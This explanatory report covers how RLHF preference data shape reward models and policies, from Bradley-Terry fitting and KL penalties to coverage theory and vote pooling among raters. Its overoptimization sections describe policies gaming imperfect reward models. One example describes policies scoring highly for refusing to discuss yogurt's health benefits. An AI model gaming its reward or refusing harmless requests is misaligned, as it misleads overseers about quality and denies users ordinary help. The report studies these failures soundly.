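# How the diversity and bias of preference data limit reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback

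## How human comparisons become a reward model and a fine-tuned model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, an AI system that writes text in reply to a prompt, on people's choices between answers. Developers turned to it because almost anyone can choose between two replies, even though nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or tactful one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score meant to predict what people would prefer. They then train the language model to earn high scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT with this method, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, still treats that pipeline as standard.

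A reward model learns from a limited set of prompts, answers and people, and fine-tuning then relies on its scores for answers that no person rated. Working out how much of the resulting failure comes from narrow or unbalanced data requires a fairly precise understanding of each step.

### The pipeline in order

InstructGPT is a useful example because OpenAI published figures describing its training data. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models on a web page, and the raters wrote some of the others. About 33,000 prompts went into the reward model's training set, and over 96% of the project's data was in English. For each prompt, the developers sampled between four and nine candidate answers, mostly from the base policy, which is the language model before RLHF. In this case, the base policy was GPT-3 after some training on human-written example answers. A team of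 about 40 contractors ranked the candidates. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, and each pair records which answer the rater preferred. The prompts, answers and recorded choices together make up the preference dataset.

The reward model was a language model with 6 billion parameters and a new final layer that output a single number instead of the next word. In the last step, the policy (the language model being trained) answered about 31,000 prompts while the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm adjusted it toward higher-scoring answers. No human rated these answers. By this step the reward model has replaced the raters entirely, unless the developers collect new comparisons of the updated policy's answers.

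Collection has since become more industrial. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes vendors that deliver comparisons in weekly batches and teams that want them collected on answers from the current family of models, because writing style differs between families. Raters may use a five- or eight-point scale to mark how strongly they prefer an answer, but training commonly reduces this to a win or loss. AI models now do some of the rating as well, though outsiders do not know how much.

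### From choices to scores

To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It makes the chance of preferring answer A to answer B, for a prompt x, depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For a comparison in which the rater chose answer w over answer l, the training loss is

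loss = −ln σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

and training lowers the average of this quantity over the whole dataset.

If 70% of raters prefer response A to response B, and Δ is A's score minus B's, the average loss on this pair is −0.7 ln σ(Δ) − 0.3 ln σ(−Δ). This is smallest when σ(Δ) = 0.7, so Δ = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The comparisons determine only the difference between the scores. Scores of 0.85 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as 10.85 and 10, so a reward model's score is meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt.

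In practice, the training data rarely contain a 70% split, because most pairs don't have several labels. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, had one contractor label most comparisons, to save money. For a single pair with a single label, the loss keeps falling however large the gap between the two scores becomes. The gap stays limited because the same network must score thousands of other pairs whose answers share features with these two, such as length, tone, a bulleted list, or a correct fact. A reward model's score is therefore a generalization from features rather than a count of votes, so it depends heavily on which features happen to correlate with winning in the dataset.

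### From scores to a fine-tuned policy

Fine-tuning looks for the policy π that maximizes

expected reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the base policy. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's answers have moved from the base policy's, and β is the optimization pressure: a large β makes movement cheap. The problem has an exact solution, which is the base policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

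π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Notation varies between papers. Ouyang and colleagues write β for the weight on the penalty, so a large β means the model changes little, and Liu and colleagues call that weight τ. In this report, β always means pressure, the inverse of that weight.

The earlier pair has a score gap of 0.85. If the base policy produces A and B equally often, the tuned policy at β = 1 produces them in the ratio 70 to 30, the same as the raters' split. At β = 5 the ratio is about 69 to 1. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) ran PPO with a penalty weight of 0.05, or β = 20, at which the exact solution would favor A by about 23 million to one. Real training runs stop well before the exact solution, often after a few passes over the prompts, but they still push the policy toward near-certainty on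 a response that only a modest majority of raters preferred.

A developer can also use the reward model without training the policy. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the base policy is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000, so the optimization pressure grows much more slowly than N.

Both methods can optimize too far against a reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and then optimized against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the smaller model's score kept rising, a pattern called overoptimization. Rater bias cannot have caused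 the fall, because the answer with the higher gold score was always labeled as preferred, which left no mistakes or disagreement in the labels. A finite dataset and an imperfect fit were enough to cause it.

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced a method (DPO) that fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It rearranges the exponential formula to use the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the base policy's as the score. DPO depends on the comparisons just as much as methods with a separate reward model do, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimization in DPO too.

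### Where narrowness and bias get in

The process starts with prompts. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it went along with the false premise because few training prompts contained one.

The candidate answers set a second limit, since a rater can only choose among those shown. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just the better of these. If both replies to a medical question are wrong, one is still recorded as preferred, and it may be the better-written one.

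InstructGPT's raters were mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and OpenAI picked them partly for how often they agreed with its own researchers.

Instructions shape raters' choices. OpenAI told its contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts, and InstructGPT later produced an answer stating that nobody can accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the two are linked. The last influence, and the easiest to overlook, is the rule for pooling ratings. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) notes that current techniques treat differences between raters as noise, so the majority wins where groups disagree.

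### Noise, bias and shortage

Three different defects can make a preference dataset a poor teacher, and they respond to different remedies.

Random label noise is the mildest of these problems. If raters hit the wrong button one time in ten on the earlier pair, where 70% would prefer A, the recorded share for A drops to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%, and the fitted reward gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66. With enough comparisons, the model will still learn to score A higher.

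Collecting more data of the same kind does not correct a systematic bias. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters pick the longer one 60% of the time. The fitted reward gap is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favor of the longer answer, when it should be zero. More such comparisons make the estimate of 0.41 more precise but do not bring it to zero.

A shortage of data is a third problem, and it limits reward models even when every label is correct. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models barely beat chance, whatever the model size. Quadrupling the data helped, but making four passes over the same data did not. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the final policy's gain over the base policy grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is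 the limit on the policy's KL divergence from the base policy. When the number of comparisons is the limiting factor, going from a thousand to a million raises the gain by only about 41%. The same law holds, with a different constant, when the labels carry random Bradley-Terry noise. It does not cover consistent bias in the labels, because the proof assumes that they follow the true rewards apart from independent errors.

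Researchers cannot tell which defect a preference dataset has from the comparisons alone. Casper and colleagues note that raters' mistakes can be correlated. For example, raters told to choose text that satisfies some constraint may all favor evasive answers. A 70–30 split between two responses may also come from one population choosing somewhat carelessly, or from two groups with firm, opposing preferences. The Bradley-Terry model fits the same reward difference, about 0.85, in both cases.

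### What makes a reward model good

People who call a reward model "good" may mean any of three things. The most common is accuracy on held-out pairs, which are comparisons from the same collection that the model did not train on. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training group 72.4% of the time, about as often as two of those raters agreed with each other (72.6%). They predicted the choices of raters held out of training 69.6% of the time. The drop is small, but the held-out raters belonged to the same hand-picked team, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models would predict the choices of people outside it.

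Accuracy on new kinds of pairs is a harder standard. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 mostly from previously unpublished prompts, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on RewardBench, the older and most widely used test. Some of that drop comes from the format, because the new test mostly requires picking the best of four answers, where guessing earns 25%, while the old one required picking the better of two. A case from *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) is less ambiguous. A reward model trained on HH-RLHF, a well-known set of human comparisons of helpful and harmless replies, gave policies high scores for refusing to discuss the health benefits of yogurt. A second reward model, which was not used to train those policies, gave the same refusals lower scores.

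Developers ultimately want a good policy, and a reward model's accuracy does not reliably predict whether it will produce one. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on different mixtures of answers, using another reward model to decide which answer in each pair was better. A model trained only on the policy's own answers correctly ranked 66.0% of pairs of the policy's answers and 63.0% of pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by other models. A model trained only on UltraFeedback reached 76.2% on UltraFeedback pairs and 58.7% on the policy's own answers. The second model would have scored higher on a benchmark built from other models' answers, but reward models of that type worked poorly for training policies and were prone to overoptimization.

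They also squeezed the true scores together without changing their order. This gave a reward model with perfect accuracy, but the policy learned more slowly from it than from models that made mistakes. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while PPO and similar algorithms respond to the size of the differences between scores for the answers the policy is likely to produce. When those differences are tiny, the policy improves slowly, even if the raters are unbiased and no prompts are missing.

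Best-of-N uses only the order of the reward model's scores, so accuracy should predict its results better than it predicts PPO's, and it does. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the RewardBench 2 score and the quality of best-of-16 answers. With PPO, the correlation mostly disappeared, and reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of about the same quality. Results were much worse when the reward model had trained on different prompts from those used in fine-tuning, which is a problem with the preference data's coverage. They were even worse when the reward model and the policy were built from different language models, which has little to do with preference data.

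Judging the policy directly is therefore the most relevant test, but it is slow and expensive. Casper and colleagues also point out that this test usually relies on human approval, the same signal that trained the reward model. If raters like confident answers whether or not they are true, the reward model will learn to favor confidence, the policy will learn to give confident answers, and raters will judge it to have improved.

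## What theory says a limited set of comparisons can teach

Suppose the true quality of an answer depends on two features, accuracy and brevity, each scored from 0 to 1:

true reward = 1 × accuracy + 0.5 × brevity

A developer knows that accuracy and brevity matter but has to estimate their weights from comparisons. If the two answers in every pair are equally brief, the brevity terms cancel out of the score difference that the Bradley-Terry model uses. Enough of these comparisons will give a very precise estimate of the accuracy weight, but however many there are, a brevity weight of 0.5 will fit them no better than 0, 2 or −3.

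Suppose training still leaves the reward model with a weight of 2 on brevity, perhaps because of its random initialization. Fine-tuning then involves a choice that the data never contained, between a long accurate answer (accuracy 1, brevity 0) and a short wrong one (accuracy 0, brevity 1). Their true rewards are 1 and 0.5, but their fitted scores are 1 and 2. If the base policy produces them equally often, the exact solution at β = 5 produces the wrong answer about 148 times as often as the accurate one. With the true reward, it would produce the accurate answer about 12 times as often as the wrong one. The error can occur even if every label in the dataset is correct. Held-out pairs from the same collection would not reveal it, because the two answers in each pair are also equally brief.

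Milder versions of this problem are probably more common. If brevity varies within pairs only a tenth as much as accuracy does, estimating its weight as precisely takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. If every gain in accuracy comes with an equal gain in brevity, the comparisons determine only the sum of the two weights, so a reward model that rewards only brevity fits them perfectly.

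### Measuring coverage

In these cases, the data lack coverage. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, measure coverage with a simple coefficient. For each answer, they divide its probability under the policy the developer wants to reach by its probability under the policy that produced the data, then average this ratio over the desired policy's answers. The coefficient is 1 if the two policies are identical. It is about 8.1 if the desired policy answers a prompt with one reply 90% of the time and a second reply 10% of the time, and the data have the reverse split. It is infinite if the data can never contain an answer that the desired policy gives.

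This is a harsh test for text, because small differences in the probability of each word multiply over a long answer. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a gentler one, which depends on what the reward model could get wrong. Let r* be the true reward and r any function the reward model could represent. For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt, the error of r is

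e(y, y′) = [r*(y) − r*(y′)] − [r(y) − r(y′)]

The single-policy concentrability coefficient, C, is the largest value over all such functions r (or zero, if that is negative) of

(average of e, with y from the target policy and y′ from a reference policy) / (root mean square of e over pairs like those in the dataset)

The denominator measures how wrong r is on the kind of pair raters compared, and so how easily the data could rule it out. The numerator measures how far r undervalues the target policy, which the developer hopes to match. The definition needs a reference policy because comparisons determine only differences between scores. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the source of one of the two answers in each pair as the reference. A large C means some reward function agrees closely with the data but still badly misjudges the target policy.

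In the two-feature case, a function with the right weight on accuracy and no weight on brevity makes no errors on the compared pairs, so the denominator of C is zero. If the target policy is briefer than the reference policy, the numerator is positive and C is infinite. If the two policies are equally brief on average, the unknown weight on brevity does no harm. The data therefore need to cover only the policy the developer wants to match, not everything a language model might write.

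Zhan and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, their algorithm comes within ε of the target policy's true reward once the number of comparisons reaches roughly

N ≈ C² × κ² × ln(G/δ) / ε²

leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic terms. Doubling C quadruples the data needed, and so does halving the tolerated shortfall ε. G counts the meaningfully different reward functions that the model could represent, and for a weighted sum of features its logarithm is roughly proportional to the number of features. The factor κ grows with the range of possible rewards. When two answers are very far apart, raters nearly always pick the better one, so their choices reveal little about the size of the gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, κ is about 5 if rewards span a range of 1 and about 150 if they span a range of 5.

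If the target policy is the reference policy itself, C is zero, and the guarantee means that with high probability the algorithm's policy is at least as good as the source of the answers in the dataset.

No algorithm can avoid the dependence on coverage. Zhan and colleagues show that, in the worst case, any method's shortfall is at least on the order of √((R − 1)/N) for large N, where N is the number of comparisons and R is the largest ratio between the target policy's probability of an answer and the dataset's. Good coverage of each step in an answer, such as each word, does not guarantee good coverage of the whole answer. If each of 20 words is twice as likely under the target policy as in the data, the whole answer is about a million times as likely. Because raters judge whole answers, in some cases a shortfall remains however many comparisons the developer collects, even though the data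 cover every step well.

### Best fit and pessimism

The algorithm behind this guarantee deliberately allows for error in its best estimate of the reward function. Standard practice is to fit the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely and then optimize against it. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use an example with four answers to prove that this can fail. Their features are abstract, but for illustration the first here means "contains an invented quotation", with a true weight of −1, and the second means "brief", with a true weight of 0.1.

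| Answer | Invented quotation | Brief | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | yes | no | −1 |
| 3 | no | no | 0 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0.1 |

All but one of the n comparisons are between answers 1 and 2, and the last is between answers 2 and 3. Answer 2 is one point worse than answer 3, but under the Bradley-Terry model it still wins about 27% of the time. When it wins, the best-fitting weight on invented quotations is positive, and a policy that maximizes the fitted reward picks answer 1 or 2, both at least one point worse than answer 4. The expected shortfall stays above 0.1 however large n is, because all the extra comparisons are about brevity.

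A pessimistic algorithm keeps every reward function that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and rates each policy by the least favorable of them. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this amounts to subtracting a penalty from the fitted score, and the penalty is large when a policy's answers depend on features that the comparisons barely varied. Only one comparison bears on invented quotations, so answers 1 and 2 get a large penalty. Answer 4 differs from answer 3 only in brevity, which the rest of the data measure well, so its penalty is small. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

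Zhu and colleagues simulated the example with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each size 100 times. The fitted reward became steadily more accurate on the kinds of differences in the data, but the policy that maximized it stayed poor, while the pessimistic policy's shortfall approached zero. Both policies used the same fitted reward, so testing it on held-out pairs could not have distinguished the two approaches.

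Ordinary RLHF has a rough form of pessimism in its KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the base policy. Researchers disagree about how far that is enough. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that with the penalty in place the plain best fit suffices, provided the data cover the base policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the exact solution makes no answer more than e^β times as likely as the base policy does, where β is the optimization pressure. Data that cover the base policy therefore also cover, less well, every policy that fine-tuning could reach. But the number of comparisons that the proof requires grows as β × e^(2β), so raising β from 1 to 5 multiplies it by about 15,000. Real training may need far fewer, because the proof shows only that this number is enough, not that it is necessary. In the paper's simulations, which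 kept β at 1, the plain best fit did almost as well as more elaborate methods.

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) examines data that do not come from the base policy. Developers often reuse comparisons of other models' answers, and staying close to the base policy then guarantees little. In one example with three possible answers, the best answer is well represented in the data, while a poor one appears in a single comparison. With a probability of at least about 10%, the poor answer wins that comparison and misleads DPO, which then loses more than 0.15 of true reward on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the weight on the KL penalty and however large the dataset. A good answer can also lose its only comparison, and DPO then makes a good base policy worse. Rashidinejad and Tian propose a more pessimistic training method that also discounts untrustworthy labels. It beat DPO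 by up to 13 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of chat answers.

The two results are compatible. The plain best fit is fairly safe when a developer collects comparisons on the base policy's own answers and optimizes gently, but it becomes risky when the developer uses a borrowed dataset or optimizes heavily.

Choosing better comparisons can also help. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking raters about the pairs whose difference in features the existing data cover worst. In the two-feature case, those are pairs that differ in brevity, and a modest number of them would show how much raters value brevity, which even a million pairs of equally brief answers could not. Huang and colleagues give a reason to collect comparisons in rounds. They prove that, under a KL penalty, a policy with a higher value also covers the optimal policy better, so each improved policy is a better source of answers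 to compare. Their bound also weakens exponentially as the pressure rises.

### How much more data buys

Even well-chosen comparisons support only a limited gain. Gao and colleagues found that, before overoptimization began, the gold score rose roughly with √K, where K is the KL divergence from the base policy. They found no equally simple rule for the number of comparisons, M. Aouad and colleagues provide one with their √min(ln M, K) law.

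Their proof uses a very simple model with a large set of possible answers. Each answer's true reward is drawn independently from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the answers is suitable. The base policy chooses without regard to reward, so its average reward is the mean of the distribution.

The first limit comes from the policy's KL divergence from the base policy. By a standard inequality from information theory, a policy at divergence K can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Minimizing this bound over t gives σ√(2K), which accounts for the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues saw.

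The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The dataset holds no information about any other answer, so the expected reward of an answer outside it is just the mean, and a policy that picks one gains nothing on average. All the gain has to come from answers that are in the dataset and suit the prompt, and there are at most about 2pM of these. Someone who knew all their rewards exactly could do no better than pick the best one. On average, the best of m draws from a normal distribution lies at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean, so the gain cannot exceed

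σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

The lower of the two ceilings applies. A developer can come within a constant factor of it by taking about √(2M) answers, comparing every pair and choosing the highest-ranked answer that suits the prompt. If the labels are noisy but the dataset is large, ranking answers by the share of comparisons they win works almost as well.

When data is the limiting factor, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 raises √ln M by only about 12%. Even this small increase assumes that the answers are independent draws, and near-copies would add less.

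In this theory, an ideal reward model gives every unseen answer the average score. Once K passes about ln(pM), more pressure neither raises nor lowers the true reward. True reward falls only if the reward model scores some unseen answers too highly, as the one with the brevity weight of 2 did. Real reward models always risk this because they score new answers by the features those answers share with old ones. Scoring by shared features can also help, since it lets a model give high scores to good answers that nobody compared. The theory accounts for this benefit only crudely, through p.

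Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of raters. They took 1,000 English prompts from a public collection of chat conversations and had one small language model write 300 pairs of answers to each. They then trained reward models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and did the same with an idealized version of KL-penalized fine-tuning.

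When the labels followed the gold scores exactly, a curve of the form a + b√ln M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest reward model, growth proportional to √M explained only 80%, and growth proportional to M explained 57%. In a second run with the two smaller sizes, Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them. The curve still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation.

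These results are good evidence that returns diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest reward model, ln M fits almost as well as its square root with clean labels and very slightly better with noisy ones. More important for diversity, the experiment cannot show whether the gain came from more comparisons or more varied prompts, because both increased together. The dataset grew from 2 prompts to 1,000, with 300 comparisons per prompt.

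### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Coverage and quantity determine how good a policy the data can support, which is separate from how quickly fine-tuning reaches that policy. Razin and colleagues attribute the slow progress with their squeezed but perfectly accurate reward model to its low reward variance, meaning that its scores vary little across the answers the policy produces for the same prompt. Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such answers.

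When the variance is low, the gradient that drives fine-tuning is small, and Razin and colleagues prove that it cannot grow quickly during training. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance a thousand times lower makes the minimum time ten times longer. In a simplified setting where each answer has its own adjustable probability, they construct a reward model that is perfectly accurate yet takes arbitrarily long to improve the policy. An almost completely inaccurate model can improve it much faster by giving one good answer a far higher score than all the others. Variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model can work well for one base policy and poorly for another.

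The preference data also affect how much a reward model's scores vary. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale and measured the variance of their scores on the base policy's answers. The variance rose steadily from 0.31 for a reward model trained only on other models' answers to 0.63 for one trained only on the base policy's own. Variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true reward after one pass over the prompts, while accuracy on other models' answers correlated at −0.51. The negative correlation is partly due to the choice of reward models, since there were only a handful and one was designed to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy matters more as training goes on. Over the first few passes, training with some imperfect reward models raised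 the true reward more than training with the true reward itself, but the gains leveled off sooner and the true reward could eventually fall.

### What the theorems take for granted

The guarantees from Zhan and colleagues and from Wu and colleagues assume that the reward model can represent the true reward. Zhu and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. When they extend it to more complicated functions, their limit on the error includes a term that does not shrink with more data. Real reward models are neural networks whose features change during training, so the formulas are a better guide to what makes data insufficient than to how many comparisons a particular project needs.

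Like the law from Aouad and colleagues, most other theorems allow for random errors in the labels but not for consistent bias. If raters are biased, training on unlimited comparisons with perfect coverage would produce a policy that does very well by their biased standard.

Most importantly, the theorems assume that everyone shares one true reward. Wu and colleagues also prove a version that needs no reward function, but it still assumes that the probability of preferring one answer to another is the same for every rater. If two groups of raters want different things, there is no single r* to learn from their comparisons, and "within ε of the best policy" is undefined until someone decides how to combine the groups' preferences.

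## What theory says about pooling raters who disagree

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the other 40% prefer B, and none of them is mistaken. The fitted score gap is ln(0.6/0.4), so if the base policy produces the two answers equally often, the exponential solution makes A more likely than B by a factor of (0.6/0.4)^β. At β = 1, the fine-tuned policy gives A 60% of the time, matching the raters. At β = 5 it gives A about 88% of the time, and at β = 10 about 98%, even though every vote for B was recorded correctly in the dataset.

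*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general rule for two answers. The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its base probability times p^β, where p is the share of raters who prefer it and β is the optimization pressure. The paper instead uses β for the weight on the KL penalty, so its exponent is 1/β. Developers typically set that weight between 0.01 and 0.1, which makes the optimization pressure 10 to 100. With an 80–20 split, equal base probabilities and a pressure of 10, the exact solution gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

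Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, splits the KL penalty into its two parts:

expected reward + a × entropy(π) − b × cross-entropy(π, π₀)

Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many answers. Cross-entropy is high when the policy gives answers that are unlikely under the base policy. Ordinary RLHF sets a equal to b, so a developer who reduces the penalty for departing from the base policy also reduces the incentive for varied answers. With a = 1, the policy in the first example returns to a 60–40 split for any value of b.

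The drawback is that this weakens the base policy's influence. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the base policy's probabilities are raised to the power of 0.1. If two answers have equal rewards but one is a million times less likely under the base policy, the new policy produces it only about four times less often. Slocum and colleagues got their best results with a between b and 1.

The main tests of Soft Preference Learning used a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on HH-RLHF, with 16 answers drawn for each of 500 prompts. Developers usually get more varied answers by raising the sampling temperature, which flattens next-word probabilities but soon produces nonsense. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine combinations of measures. In a separate test on grade-school math, it beat standard DPO by 10% on hard problems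 with 128 attempts at each, but DPO did best on easy and medium problems. It also made models less overconfident on multiple-choice questions. These experiments mostly measured variety and accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence that the method would represent minority opinions fairly.

### Borda count

With more than two answers, the outcome no longer depends only on which answer the majority prefers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when the reward model's input leaves out something that affects raters' choices, such as their income. They call the missing information hidden context, and prove that standard preference learning then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average share of wins against the others.

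Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Some of its answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The values below are made up to show the effect, and each student always picks the answer worth more to them.

| Answer | Value to high-income students (80%) | Value to low-income students (20%) | Average value | Borda count |
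|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| Pell Grant information | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| General encouragement | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |

The grant information has the highest average value, but essay advice has the highest Borda count. If the reply gives essay advice instead, high-income students gain 0.1 and low-income students lose 0.9. If these two answers were the only candidates, a policy at β = 5 would mention the grant about once in a thousand replies.

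A better algorithm could not fix this with the same data. If low-income students valued the grant information at 0.11 instead of 1.0, they would make the same choices, but essay advice would be the better answer on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons. Borda count does recover it when the hidden differences act like independent noise with the same distribution for every answer. Giving less weight to extreme preferences, as Borda count does, may also be useful because it limits the influence of a small group with dangerous ones.

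Borda count also depends on which other answers the raters saw. Suppose we add C, a slightly worse version of B, to the original 60–40 case. The majority ranks the answers A, B, C, and the minority ranks them B, C, A. A still beats each of the others 60–40, but its Borda count is 0.6 and B's is 0.7, because B beats C every time. Adding C therefore reverses the result, and the Bradley-Terry fit now puts B about 0.31 above A. With an even base policy, the tuned policy at β = 5 gives B about 82% of the time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure to pick the head-to-head winner among the faults that reward learning inherits from Borda count.

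The majority could make A win again by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. Raters who understand the system therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) design a scheme of charges that makes honesty each rater's best strategy. Borda count results from the usual training loss, and *Differential Voting* (2026) shows that other losses implement other voting rules.

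The Borda theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Neither condition holds in practice, but Siththaranjan and colleagues found a similar conflict in HH-RLHF, where some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, and one trained only on the helpfulness comparisons did so 52.4% of the time. The rate was 25.1% for a model trained on both, whose input didn't include which question each rater had answered.

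### How much the choices reveal about stakes

The college example may be too pessimistic, because people with mild preferences often choose inconsistently. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes each person follows a Bradley-Terry model with their own values, multiplied by a sharpness s. At s = 5, a high-income student in the example picks essay advice over the grant information 62% of the time, while a low-income student picks the grant information 99% of the time. Essay advice then wins almost exactly half of all comparisons. At s = 10 it wins about 58%, so the majority's preference prevails again.

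Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, the best achievable average value divided by the average value that a method delivers. If each person supplies one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

which is about 2.5 at s = 5. Standard RLHF can do much worse. Its worst-case distortion is at least roughly s for large s when nothing ties the policy to the base policy, and it can grow exponentially with s under a limit on KL divergence.

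Nash learning from human feedback comes close to the best possible bound in both settings. It replaces the single score with a search for a policy that no other policy within the KL limit would beat in a majority of comparisons. This protects average value in the worst case but guarantees nothing to a particular minority. At s = 10 with no KL limit, Nash learning would still choose essay advice over the grant information.

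### Why a diverse rater pool is not enough

A perfectly representative pool would still produce the 98% policy in the opening example. Recruiting more people from a minority changes the vote shares, but the reward model still combines everyone's votes into one score. At β = 10, raising a group's share of the raters from 20% to 40% raises its preferred answer's share of the policy's responses from about one in a million to 1.7%. If the group grew past half, its answer would start to crowd out the other group's.

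The reward model can serve both groups only if the prompt helps tell them apart. A student who mentions a low family income can get a high-scoring answer about grants, while a student who asks only how to prepare for college gets the answer that suits most people who ask that question.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a study in Malaysia to look for answers that pooling would discard. A person asked when the country became independent might reasonably say 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Twenty participants from several ethnic groups and regions judged answers to 107 prompts. Each prompt had three answers and three judges, who could accept as many answers as they liked. On 79% of the prompts, two or more answers were each accepted by at least two of the three judges, so keeping only the most accepted answer would discard another that a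 majority had accepted.

That figure is weak evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of the answers, and random acceptance at that rate would have given about 80% of the prompts two or more answers with majority support. The study does show that a forced choice can hide much of the support for an answer. One set of answers had majority support on 73 prompts but came first on only 14. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, so they did not measure how much of this support its scores would reflect.

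### When disagreement is error

Majority amplification can also be useful. Suppose every rater would prefer A on reflection, but 40% of the votes go to B through haste or confusion. The dataset looks the same as before, but a policy that gives A 98% of the time has correctly removed the errors. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) attributes this kind of noise to inattention, unclear guidelines and administrative mistakes, and recommends fixing the task. It treats disagreement as worth keeping when a task requires raters to draw on their own beliefs and experiences. Slocum and colleagues also concede that overweighting the majority can clean up noisy data. They suspect that noise in HH-RLHF, where raters disagree on 37% of the data, explains part of the drop in quality when their method strongly favors variety.

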